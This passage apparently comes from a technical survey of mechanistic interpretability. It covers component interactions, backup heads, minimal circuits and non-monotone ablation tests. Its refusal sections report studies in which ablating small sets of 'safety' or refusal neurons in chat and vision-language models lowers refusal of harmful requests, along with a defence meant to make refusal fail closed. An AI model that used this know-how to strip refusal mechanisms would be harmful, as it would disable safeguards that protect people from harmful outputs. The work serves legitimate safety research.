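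where curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. The square has a curvature of 2, so the limit in this example is 1 × 3 × 2 = 6, which the interaction reaches exactly. If M or the rest is the same on both prompts, the interaction is zero. It is also zero if the later layers simply add the two contributions, however large they are.

### How the two scores rank heads

This limit suggests that noising and denoising should agree only on prompts that are nearly the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all the attention heads in a model by each score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

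| Task and change between prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| verb agreement, one word made singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| choosing a name, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| choosing a later year, first year changed | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| choosing a name, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| choosing a name, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
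| choosing a later year, first year changed | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

None of these tasks concerns refusal. There is little reason to expect close agreement for refusal, because a request for a bomb and a request for a cake differ by more than a singular or plural ending, and chat models are larger than GPT-2 XL.

Using more similar prompts makes the interaction smaller, but it can hide components. Replacing all the names in the name task removes the repetition, which exposes the heads that detect it. One of these heads has the second-highest noising score of all 144. When the names are only swapped, one name still occurs twice, and the same head is no longer in the top 26.

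The name task is useful for checking rankings because earlier researchers identified 26 heads in its circuit partly by removing whole groups. With all names replaced, the two scores rank these heads very differently:

| Heads | Ranks by noising | Ranks by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| the main head that copies the correct name | 12 | 1 |
| four backups that behave like it | 15 to 128 | 4 to 12 |
| nine heads that help detect the repeated name | 2 to 26 | 19 to 139 |

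The main copying head has a pure effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, leaving a noising score of only 0.294, because other heads largely make up for its removal from the intact run. The detection heads show the opposite pattern. One has a noising score of 1.082 but a denoising score of 0.020, because restoring it alone helps little when the heads it works with still carry values from the other prompt.

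Keeping the top 26 heads by noising score would find 19 of the 26 known heads. Keeping the top 26 by denoising score would find 14, and combining the two lists would find 23. The other three known heads push the model towards the wrong name, so they rank at or near the bottom on both scores.

Transformers compiled from programs mostly don't have this problem. The compiler, Tracr, stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. So patching one variable can produce an interaction only if a later operation combines it with something else that differs between the prompts. This never happened in most of the compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. ACDC's perfect recovery of two compiled circuits is therefore weak evidence that it would work as well on a trained model.

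### Interactions among more than two components

For a larger set, the joint effect is

E(set) = sum of single effects + sum of pair interactions + sum of triple interactions + …

A triple interaction is the effect of removing three components together, minus their single effects and pair interactions. Interactions among larger groups are defined the same way. Ten components have 10 single effects and 1,013 interactions.

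Measuring every pair may not be enough. If any one of three heads can trigger refusal, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so all the single effects and pair interactions are zero. The effect appears only when all three are removed. Qin and colleagues found a real example in Llama 3.2 1B, where four neurons were necessary only as a group.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed number for each pair is the wrong summary. It can't show that two components need each other in one context and replace each other in another. They instead measure how much a component improves the result when added to each possible set of the others, and divide its largest gain into three parts:

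- *unique*: its smallest gain in any context;
- *redundant*: its gain when added alone, minus its smallest gain;
- *synergistic*: its largest gain, minus its gain when added alone.

In the first table of this section, a component that needs a partner gains 0 alone and 6 with the partner, so its contribution is all synergistic. A component that has a substitute gains 6 alone and 0 with the substitute, so its contribution is all redundant. But the labels can mislead for a component that opposes another. The component that cancels part of what A adds gains 0 alone and −4 when A is present, so its redundant part is 4 even though it is no substitute for A. Only its unique part, −4, indicates the opposition.

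The main theorem of Aghilar and colleagues concerns a network that computes the exclusive or of three random bits. Knowing one or two of the bits does not help predict the answer. Some standard measures therefore give every pair an interaction of zero, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of ¼ or −¼. The three-part measure correctly classifies each bit's contribution as entirely synergistic. Aghilar and colleagues proved this only for the three-bit example and say that it isn't a general impossibility result.

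They also applied the measure to ten heads from the name circuit in GPT-2 small, running all 1,024 subsets. Three of the heads had gains of −0.235, −0.052 and −0.020 when added alone, so a search for helpful single heads would have discarded them. But their synergistic parts were 1.018, 0.586 and 0.461. Among pairs, synergy was strongest between the steering heads and an *induction head*, which continues patterns from earlier in the text and here helps detect the repeated name. This agrees with the negative removal interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found.

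Other results are harder to interpret. The summary describes pairs of heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but the three name-copying heads averaged higher for synergy (0.272) than for redundancy (0.165). The induction head and a head that detects duplicates scored as substitutes, whereas Chen and colleagues found that induction heads depend on input from such a head. Each pair's score is the largest value over all contexts, so one unusual combination of missing heads can determine it.

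For longer lists, Aghilar and colleagues provide a version that samples subsets, but it can miss the context in which a component is least useful and so overstate the unique part.

### Searching for a set directly

A search can take interactions into account without measuring each one, by scoring whole sets. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, do this with a method similar to SafeSeek's learned masks. Each component has a number m between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

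(1 − m) × its normal output + m × its output on another prompt.

Gradient descent adjusts all the m values together to make the joint effect as large as possible. One penalty discourages using many components, and another discourages values between 0 and 1. Both penalties grow during the search, which stops when the number of components with m above 0.5 is at or below the researcher's limit.

Yan and colleagues looked for heads that affect gender bias, measured by how much patching changed the relative probability of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. They compared their method with keeping the highest single scores (rank and cut) and with adding heads one at a time (add with rescoring). These are the results for GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads:

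| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7 minutes |
| rank and cut | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 minutes |
| add with rescoring | 0.208 | 0.237 | 6 hours |
| joint search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 minutes |

Joint search nearly matched the results of rescoring in 1/229 of the time. It was also faster than rank and cut, and this advantage grew with model size because joint search doesn't need a separate run for every head. In GPT-2 XL, joint search took 3.5 minutes, while rank and cut took 29.

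The choice of method changed which heads were selected much more than it changed the effect. When selecting 20% of the heads in GPT-2 small on a second dataset, joint search achieved an effect of 0.115 and rank and cut achieved 0.111, but only 44% of the heads that either method chose were chosen by both. Two methods can therefore seem equally successful by effect while identifying quite different components, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know where a behaviour is located.

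Joint search wasn't always better than rank-and-cut. With 10% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 0.366 on the first dataset, compared with 0.450 for rank-and-cut. Like SafeSeek, it doesn't necessarily find a minimal set. When Yan and colleagues searched over heads and MLP neurons together, the method selected almost only neurons, so they had to group the neurons in each layer into a single unit. They didn't test refusal.

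### Refusal neurons that nearly add up

Single scores can also predict joint effects well, and the clearest example concerns refusal. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) studied MLP neurons in Qwen3 4B, a small chat model. They defined a direction in the final residual stream that separates typical first words of a refusal from those of a compliant answer. The model's position along this direction is a *linear readout*, a weighted sum of the values in that stream. A neuron's direct contribution is its activation multiplied by how far its output vector points in that direction.

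Liu and colleagues selected the 50 most important of the model's 350,208 neurons and added up their contributions on 16 harmful prompts. They then ablated all 50 together and compared the fall in the readout with this sum. They repeated the test with larger sets and with a second model:

| Neurons removed | Qwen3 4B: predicted fall | Measured fall | Error | Llama 3.2 3B: measured fall compared with prediction |
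|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.5 | 37.9 | 3.7% | 11% larger |
| 200 | 53.5 | 56.9 | 6.7% | 22% larger |
| 1,000 | 61.4 | 66.1 | 8.6% | 37% larger |

They also ablated pairs of the most important neurons in Qwen3 4B. For pairs with a measurable effect, the joint effect differed from the sum of the two single effects by 2.2% on average.

Part of the explanation is that neurons in the same layer take the same input, so removing one can't change another's activation. Liu and colleagues conclude that effects within a layer add up exactly. This is true of what the neurons add to the residual stream, but because later layers process that stream, the effect of removing two neurons on the model's output can still differ from the sum of their separate effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average error was 6.4% for pairs in the same layer and 25.9% for pairs in different layers. Seven of the 15 neurons in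 that test were in the last layer, where almost no computation follows, so many of the same-layer pairs could hardly interact.

The selection method also favours additivity. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by their direct contribution to the readout, and the ones they found in Qwen3 4B were all in the last fifth of the layers. An early head that detects harm and acts through dozens of later components would be a much harder test. Additivity is most likely for late components that write directly to the output and each make a small contribution. Even then it is worth measuring, because Llama 3.2 3B had a shortfall that interactions between pairs of neurons did not explain, and its cause is unknown. In two other models, the single effects were too small to measure, so the pair test was uninformative.

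A linear readout is also a limited guide to behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' first check, ablating the 50 neurons in Qwen3 4B appeared to switch the model from refusing to complying on 12 of 14 prompts. But in a test with 520 harmful prompts, the ablated model gave harmful answers to only 3, all with disclaimers. On 57% of the prompts, it replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. The first check probably counted such warnings as compliance. The readout measures the model's preference for certain opening words, and the neurons mainly control those words rather than the decision to decline.

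Even if contributions to a readout add up perfectly, their effects on a yes-or-no behaviour may not, because the behaviour changes only when the total crosses a threshold. Liu and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.5 2B would correct false claims in 16 prompts. Removing one neuron stopped 1 correction and removing another stopped 2, but removing both stopped 5.

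## Redundancy: components that matter only after others are gone

Suppose head A normally triggers refusal, and head B contributes almost nothing unless A is missing. The two heads form an OR gate, so removing either one alone changes little, and testing heads one at a time misses both. Comparing activity may also miss B, because B is nearly idle while A is present. Researchers call B's takeover after the loss of A *self-repair*.

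### From GPT-2 to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues described such backups in 2022, in GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task. Three *name-mover* heads copy the correct name to the output. Removing them reduced performance surprisingly little, because other heads, the *backup name-movers*, compensated for most of the damage. Wang and colleagues suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

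McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, replacing an attention layer's output made a later attention layer contribute more to the model's answer. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, the later layers together made up for about 70% of the loss.

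Some of that compensation came instead from late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the score of the model's preferred answer and lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from these blocks. So there were already two candidate mechanisms in 2023, since a later component might add something new or might just lower the answer's score less.

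### Measuring each head twice

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a proof that a whole class of scores can't detect a fully dormant backup. Let q be 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is gone, and let b be the backup's activation. The model's output is

q + (1 − q)b.

In the intact model, q and b are both 1. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so removing b changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. A third component, n, also has an activation of 1 but never affects the output, so its ablation effect and gradient are 0 too. Any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model must therefore give b and n the same value. Once q is removed, the output equals b, so removing b as well lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

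The remedy is to measure each candidate u twice:

score(u) = effect of removing u once the primaries are gone − effect of removing u from the intact model.

The effect is the variance of the resulting logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. A head that matters equally in both states scores zero, so the subtraction separates backups from heads that were already important. The method needs two evaluations per candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the three primaries. In Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 1,024 heads took six minutes on one GPU.

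*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives these losses for the name task, where the intact model favours the correct name by a margin of 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of their single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group appears almost unnecessary while the other is in place. The interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, and the positive sign indicates that the groups substitute for each other. About half of the margin remains when all 11 heads are removed, so other components must contribute too.

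The researchers then checked whether the score could pick out the eight known backups. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind, which would be 0.5 with guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best attribution method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Even so, the top eight heads under conditional co-ablation included only four of the eight backups. The best intact-model method had none in its top eight.

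Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name did even better, at 0.96, without removing anything. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the ranking uses knowledge of what a backup for this task has to do. Nobody has comparable knowledge about refusal.

In a further test, the researchers removed the primaries and froze the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups couldn't react to the removal. The margin fell by another 0.57, so the backups' reaction protects the answer.

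The main limitation is that the researcher has to supply the primaries. Using sets of three other heads that did similar damage instead gave a recovery of only about 0.40, worse than guessing. The evidence from larger models is also weaker. In eight of them, the researchers removed four primary heads for continuing repeated text, together with ten heads chosen by the score. Averaged over model families, this did 6.7 times as much damage as removing the primaries with ten random heads. Choosing the ten heads with a gradient method that used only the intact model did 6.9 times as much.

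### Three rounds of searching for refusal neurons

For refusal, the most thorough search for backups is the study of ten vision-language models by Li, Zhang and colleagues. They didn't know the primaries in advance, so they used whatever neurons their first round found. Each round had four steps:

1. *Screening.* They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones by the activations in each layer. They scored each neuron by the difference between its average activations in the two groups, in units of standard deviation, and took the sign from the probe. Neurons more than three standard deviations from their layer's average became candidates.
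2. *Patching.* They replaced a candidate's activation with its average over harmless prompts and measured the fall in the first-token refusal score.
3. *Comparison with controls.* Disturbing almost any neuron shifts the output slightly, so they also patched 300 neurons from outside the candidate list, spread over the layers in the same proportions. They confirmed a candidate only if its effect stood out from those of the controls.
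4. *Silencing.* They fixed every confirmed neuron at its harmless average and started again, with a new probe and new controls.

The third step needs a correction for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 500 irrelevant neurons would produce about 25 false positives. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the confirmed neurons below 5%.

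The table gives the neurons found in each round with text prompts, and how many percentage points the refusal rate fell after ablating all of them. The first set of prompts resembles those used in the search. The second comes from Do-Not-Answer, a separate collection of harmful questions.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total | Fall, similar prompts | Fall, Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
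| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76 | 22 | 7 | 105 | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 34 | 10 | 4 | 48 | 33.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 55 | 26 | 11 | 92 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 50 | 10 | 13 | 73 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 67 | 30 | 3 | 100 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 | 130 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 60 | 11 | 11 | 82 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 43 | 21 | 13 | 77 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
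| Gemma 4 31B | 64 | 29 | 30 | 123 | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 | 51 | 29.5 | 8.0 |

The first round found between 38% and 78% of each model's final set. A study that stopped there would have missed 342 of the 881 neurons. Three rounds may not be enough either, since the last one still found 30 neurons in Gemma and 25 in one of the Qwen models.

Ablating the neurons did little general harm. Perplexity rose by at most 7.4%, and accuracy on a knowledge test changed by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models tested. The effect on refusal was smaller on Do-Not-Answer than on the familiar prompts, but much larger on another set of 472 harmful requests, selected because at least eight of the ten models refused them. On those requests, refusal fell by 43 points on average, and by between 8 and 87 points in individual models. In some models the neurons affect the wording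 of refusals more than the decision to refuse.

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the neurons found in later rounds as backups that stronger neurons had masked. Some probably are, but the procedure would find new neurons in later rounds even without any self-repair. Each round tested only the highest-ranked candidates, so excluding the confirmed neurons allowed others to be tested, and the new probe changed the ranking. The new controls also moved the threshold, so a neuron that narrowly failed in round one could pass in round two even if its effect had not changed. Patching the later neurons in the intact model would help identify true backups, which should have little effect until the earlier neurons are silenced. Repeating the whole search without silencing anything would also help.

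The search for neurons that respond to harmful images paired 2,417 harmful images and as many safe ones with the same neutral question. It found far fewer neurons, only 0 to 9 per model and 40 in all, even though it included one more type of neuron. It found none in Gemma, which is interesting because Gemma refused more than 90% of these prompts by the keyword measure. It also found none in GLM, but this means little because GLM refused only 5.7% of them. Ablating the visual neurons lowered refusal on similar images by 3 to 40 points, but had no consistent effect on a separate set.

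The researchers conclude that no small group of single neurons controls refusal of visual harm. That is plausible, but strong redundancy could produce the same result. If any of 20 neurons could trigger refusal alone, the first round would confirm none of them, leaving nothing to silence, and later rounds would also fail. Repeated detection can find backup neurons only if the primary neurons have some effect of their own.

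### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that some components, which they call *counterweights*, always oppose a signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength. Deleting the source of the signal also removes this opposition, so the behaviour suffers less than expected even though no component has switched on to repair it.

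In a made-up example, a primary component adds 6 to a refusal score and the rest of the model adds 3. A second component is either a counterweight, which subtracts a third of whatever the primary adds, or a backup, which adds 2, but only when the primary has been removed.

| Intervention | Score with a counterweight | Score with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 9 |
| remove the primary | 3 | 5 |
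| remove the primary and freeze the second component | 1 | 3 |
| remove only the second component | 9 | 9 |
| remove both | 3 | 3 |
| halve the primary's output | 5 | 6 |

Removing the primary lowers the score by 4 points in both cases, and freezing the second component lowers it by 2 more in both, so neither result can distinguish the two accounts. Two other tests can. Removing the second component alone raises the score only if it is a counterweight, and removing it along with the primary lowers the score by more than 4 points only if it is a backup. The last row suggests a third test, which is to weaken the primary in stages. A counterweight's contribution should change steadily, while that of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump.

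Ahmad and colleagues used the test in stages. They asked four chat models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between "true" and "false". The researchers set these core neurons to a *dose* λ, which is 1 at their normal value, −1 at their value for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

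contribution = own + γλ.

A negative γ means that the contribution rises as the signal weakens. The slope γ was clearly different from zero for 68 of the 81 neurons, and negative for 52 of those. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model and raised it by 0.47 when the core neurons had their opposite values. All 81 were chosen because their outputs favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different elsewhere in the models.

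The lines also predicted 65% to 91% of the variation at two doses left out of the fit. This is good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence for an exact straight line, because a gentle curve through the three fitted doses predicted the other two better.

The results for GPT-2's name task are mixed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* weakened the primary heads by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the backup heads' output grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. This growth is close to proportional and shows no threshold, although the figures are averages over eight heads and could hide individual heads that switch on at different points. After full removal, the backup heads' direct contribution to the margin rose by 1.11 points, while that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39. At least half of the compensation between heads therefore came from outside the known backups, in a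 group whose combined contribution had previously counted against the correct name.

Yet the backups do more than stop opposing the primaries. Once the primaries are gone, removing the eight backups causes a further loss of 1.02 points, compared with 0.30 in the intact model. In the made-up example, removing the counterweight along with the primary causes no further loss. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small. Seven followed a straight line with a negative slope, and the slope was steepest by far for a head already known to suppress the predicted name. Two documented backups had no measurable slope. One of them is the main example of a dormant backup in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, where its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21. The two studies disturbed different sets of primaries and measured different effects, so the results may not conflict.

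Both mechanisms probably operate in GPT-2. The most doubtful claim is that backups stay inactive until other components fail. A researcher could settle this by weakening all the primaries in small steps, plotting each backup separately, and checking whether it helps or opposes the answer when the primaries are at full strength. Neither study tested refusal. The distinction matters for any list of refusal components because a backup, unlike a pure counterweight, can keep the model refusing after other components fail.

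### Many minimal sets

Redundancy also means there may be more than one smallest set. Suppose refusal needs C and either A or B, like the refusal signal in the eight-component model. Then {A, C} and {B, C} are both smallest sets. A search for the smallest set returns one of them and, by design, leaves out either head A or head B. A better algorithm would do the same, because a set containing both heads wouldn't be the smallest.

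The number of alternatives grows quickly with the number of steps. If a behaviour takes ten steps and either of two heads can perform each step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest sets, all drawn from the same 20 heads. Two of these sets chosen at random would share only five of their ten heads on average. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports real cases in small networks, where several different circuits reproduced the full network's behaviour with no error.

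Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative circuits in three pre-trained language models. Each question took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to his enemy, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone. This usually changed the model's preferred answer to the first step's answer, such as Simba instead of Scar. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons to see which could change the answer on their own.

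Patching a few neurons was often enough to change the answer, and the smallest successful subsets ranged from one neuron to eight. For some of the questions where patching all 12 neurons changed the answer, there were two minimal subsets that shared no neurons and could each change it alone. This was true of 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3 1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma 3 1B. Such alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the models were less confident, but for only 4 of the 13 on which they were more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

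These subsets are closer to breaking sets than to sufficient sets, and they can be explained without backups. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 1 point. If the lead is 2.5 points, any three neurons can reverse it, so there are 220 minimal sets, and many pairs of them don't overlap. If the lead is 6.5 points, reversing it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. This would account for the effect of confidence, and the neurons' effects in Yavuz's experiment were fairly close to additive.

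### One set or all of them

A single minimal set is enough to show whether a small part of the model can produce refusals, or how one mechanism works from start to finish. Listing every backup would only complicate the explanation.

The union of all minimal sets is more useful for preserving refusal. If compressing a model destroys B but leaves A and C intact, the model still refuses and an inspection of {A, C} reveals no damage, but the model has lost its backup. Anyone claiming that refusal depends on nothing outside the listed components also needs the union.

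Some developers may even want redundancy. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence intended to keep a model safe when part of its refusal mechanism fails. The researchers ablated safety neurons identified with Wei and colleagues' method. In the original Llama 3 8B, 88% of harmful requests then succeeded, and accuracy on harmless tasks fell by 13%. After training with the defence, 78% succeeded, and accuracy fell by nearly 25%. The paper attributes this to greater redundancy among the safety neurons. It could also mean that safety and general ability now share more neurons, which would explain the larger loss of accuracy.

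Finding the union of all sufficient sets takes more work than finding one set. After finding {A, C}, the researcher has to exclude one member at a time, because removing both would hide B, which can't produce a refusal without C. Excluding only A leads the search to {B, C}, while excluding only C leaves no sufficient set to find, which shows that every sufficient set needs C.

Researchers can also find backup components through breaking sets. On a monotone test, every member of a minimal breaking set also belongs to a minimal sufficient set. If x is a member of a minimal breaking set T, removing the rest of T leaves a model that still passes, so the remaining components contain a minimal sufficient set. That set must share a member with T, and x is the only one left. The same argument works in the other direction, so the minimal breaking sets and the minimal sufficient sets contain the same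 components overall. In the example, the minimal breaking sets are {C} and {A, B}, which together include all three components. The hitting-set algorithm in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* collects small breaking sets while searching for a smallest sufficient set, so a researcher could also report those breaking sets to include the backups that the final answer leaves out.

However, the union can become too large to be useful. When many small effects add up to cross a threshold, nearly every contributing neuron belongs to some minimal set. In the example with the 2.5-point lead, each of the 12 neurons belongs to such a set, although removing any two of them does not change the model's answer. In such cases, a list of how much each neuron contributes would be more informative than a list of the union's members.

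## Non-monotonicity: when removing more does less damage

Many of the guarantees so far depend on a monotone test, meaning that a passing set still passes when it gains components. Trained models violate this assumption, as did the toy networks built for that purpose in earlier sections.

### Removing 26 heads or all 144

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of GPT-2 small's name circuit, the model's other 118 heads, or both, replacing each head's output with its value from a prompt that contained different names. The table gives the average fall in the correct name's lead over the wrong one, in logits, for 1,000 pairs of prompts:

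| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | 1.44 |
| Circuit ablated | 4.75 | 3.68 |

Ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating the 26 in the circuit, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. While the circuit is intact, ablating the other heads loses 1.44 points. Once the circuit is ablated, the other heads push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well recovers 1.08 points.

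Only attention heads move information between positions. With all 144 replaced, the last position receives no information about the original names, so the correct name's lead should be close to zero. That would put the original lead at about 3.7 points. Ablating only the circuit lowers the lead further, to about 1 point below zero, so the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

This shows that the measurement isn't monotone, but a sensible yes-or-no test might not be affected. For example, both ablated models would fail a test that required 90% of the original lead. Individual heads are a more practical problem. Ablating one of the two heads that favour the wrong name raises the lead by 1.25 points, so a set that narrowly passes without this head could fail once it is added. But when the three name-mover heads are already gone, ablating the same head lowers the lead by 0.27 points. The effect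 of ablating one of the backup heads also reverses, from raising the lead by 0.36 points in the intact model to lowering it by 0.24 without the name-movers.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this pattern for edges, the connections between components. On both the name task and the task of choosing a later year, removing every edge in the model did less damage than removing only the circuit's edges. A fully ablated model is therefore a poor reference point for the worst possible damage. If full ablation's loss of 3.68 points counts as 100% damage, ablating the 26 heads does 129%. Shi and colleagues instead compared each circuit with random circuits of increasing size.

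They also tested whether a model's performance without the circuit was statistically independent of its original performance, as it should be if only the circuit contributed to the task. Two circuits in models compiled from programs passed this test, but the name and later-year circuits did not. The rest of GPT-2 evidently still responds to the task without the circuit, which fits the finding that the other 118 heads then make the wrong name more likely than the right one.

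### Signs of the same problem in refusal

The evidence for refusal is weaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues searched ten vision-language models for visual safety neurons and found a few in eight of them. When they ablated these neurons and paired harmful images with a neutral question, refusal rose in six models and fell in two. The largest change was in Qwen3-VL 2B, where ablating four neurons raised refusal from 56% to 80%. With 472 prompts per model, chance could explain a change of a point or two, but not one of 24 points. If a test required a refusal rate of 70% on these prompts, the full model would fail and the model without the four neurons would pass.

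The search had selected each of the four neurons because patching it lowered the refusal score on a different collection of images, so this result doesn't show that they suppress refusal in general. When the request itself was harmful, ablating all four lowered refusal by only 0.8 points. The effect of removing a component can therefore change sign depending on the prompts, and a test may be monotone on one set of prompts but not on another.

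The same researchers removed directions from one layer of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, starting with those that best separated harmful images from harmless ones. The table gives the fall in keyword-rated refusal, in percentage points:

| Directions removed | Chosen directions | Random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 10 | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| 20 | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| 50 | 53 | 25 | 28 |
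| 100 | 43 | 16 | 27 |

Removing 100 directions lowered refusal by 10 points less than removing 50. The effect of removing random directions also shrank, by 9 points, so the choice of directions explains little of the difference. Perplexity changed by 38% at 100 directions, which suggests that the model's general behaviour had also changed. This result therefore provides almost no evidence about refusal.

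Two earlier results are more persuasive. Copying one more safety-trained MLP block into a model could lower refusal. Removing five heads from Llama 2 led to fewer harmful answers than removing three, though nonsense replies explain some of that difference. Refusal tests probably violate monotonicity, but nobody appears to have measured how often. A researcher could estimate this by adding random components to sets that pass and counting how many of the larger sets fail.

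### What goes wrong in each search

Backward elimination can stop too early even when the components don't interact. Suppose a refusal score is the sum of three heads' contributions: P adds 3, Q adds 2 and N subtracts 1, for a total of 4. The test accepts scores from 3 to 4.5, because the altered model should refuse about as much as the original. Removing only N gives 5, removing only Q gives 2 and removing only P gives 1. All three removals fail the test, so the search keeps all three heads, even though P alone scores 3 and would pass.

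If the test only requires a score of at least 3, a single pass ends at {P} when it tries removing N first and at {P, Q} when it tries removing Q first. A second pass would reduce {P, Q} to {P}, but no number of passes helps with the two-sided test.

Binary search has a different problem. It assumes that if removing the first k components fails, removing more will fail too. In the eight-component model, suppose the search removes components in the order G, H, D, F, E, A, B, C:

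| Number removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one removed | none | G | H | D | F | E | A | B | C |
| Test | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The search first tries removing four components. That fails because E remains without D to cancel it, so the search discards the right-hand half of the table. It then tries removing two and three, and returns the six components left after removing G and H. The discarded half contained {B, C}, one of the smallest sets.

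Non-monotonicity also affects the common practice of removing components in ranked order until the behaviour breaks. In the table of directions, removing 10 directions lowers refusal by 40 points, removing 20 lowers it by only 37, and removing 50 lowers it by 53. It is true that ten directions are enough for a 40-point fall, but readers could wrongly infer that any larger number would be enough too. Plotting the fall in refusal against the number of directions removed would avoid this misunderstanding.

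Delta debugging keeps its guarantee of a 1-minimal set, but it can no longer safely skip the subsets of failed sets.

### Making the test monotone

Replacing the removed components' values with those from the harmless run, instead of with zero, made the test monotone in the eight-component model. This is worth trying, but it doesn't always work. In the GPT-2 experiment, the replacement values also came from a matched prompt, yet removing more heads still did less damage.

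The tests in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* are monotone by design, but they need a verifier, so their main cost is time. These are the averages for one pass of elimination when the verifier had to cover only a range of replacement values, not a range of inputs as well:

| Network | Components | Time with zero ablation | Time with verification | Size with zero ablation | Size with verification |
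|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 | under 0.1 s | 3 minutes | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.1 s | 12 minutes | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.3 s | 48 minutes | 32.6 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.1 s | 90 minutes | 65.1 | 65.6 |

The stronger test hardly changed the size of the circuits, so its only drawback for a small vision network is the extra computing time. Nobody can run the verification on a chat model.

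### Estimating monotonicity during the search

Tao and Xue let delta debugging estimate how far it can rely on monotonicity. Their method keeps a count M, which starts at 0. When a set passes, M rises by 1, unless an earlier test has already failed on a larger set containing it. In that case the pass violates monotonicity, and M falls by 1. Failed tests don't change M. Whenever the search is about to test a subset of a failed set, it skips the test with probability

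1/(1 + e⁻ᴹ).

This is 50% at the start, 73% when M is 1 and 95% when M is 3.

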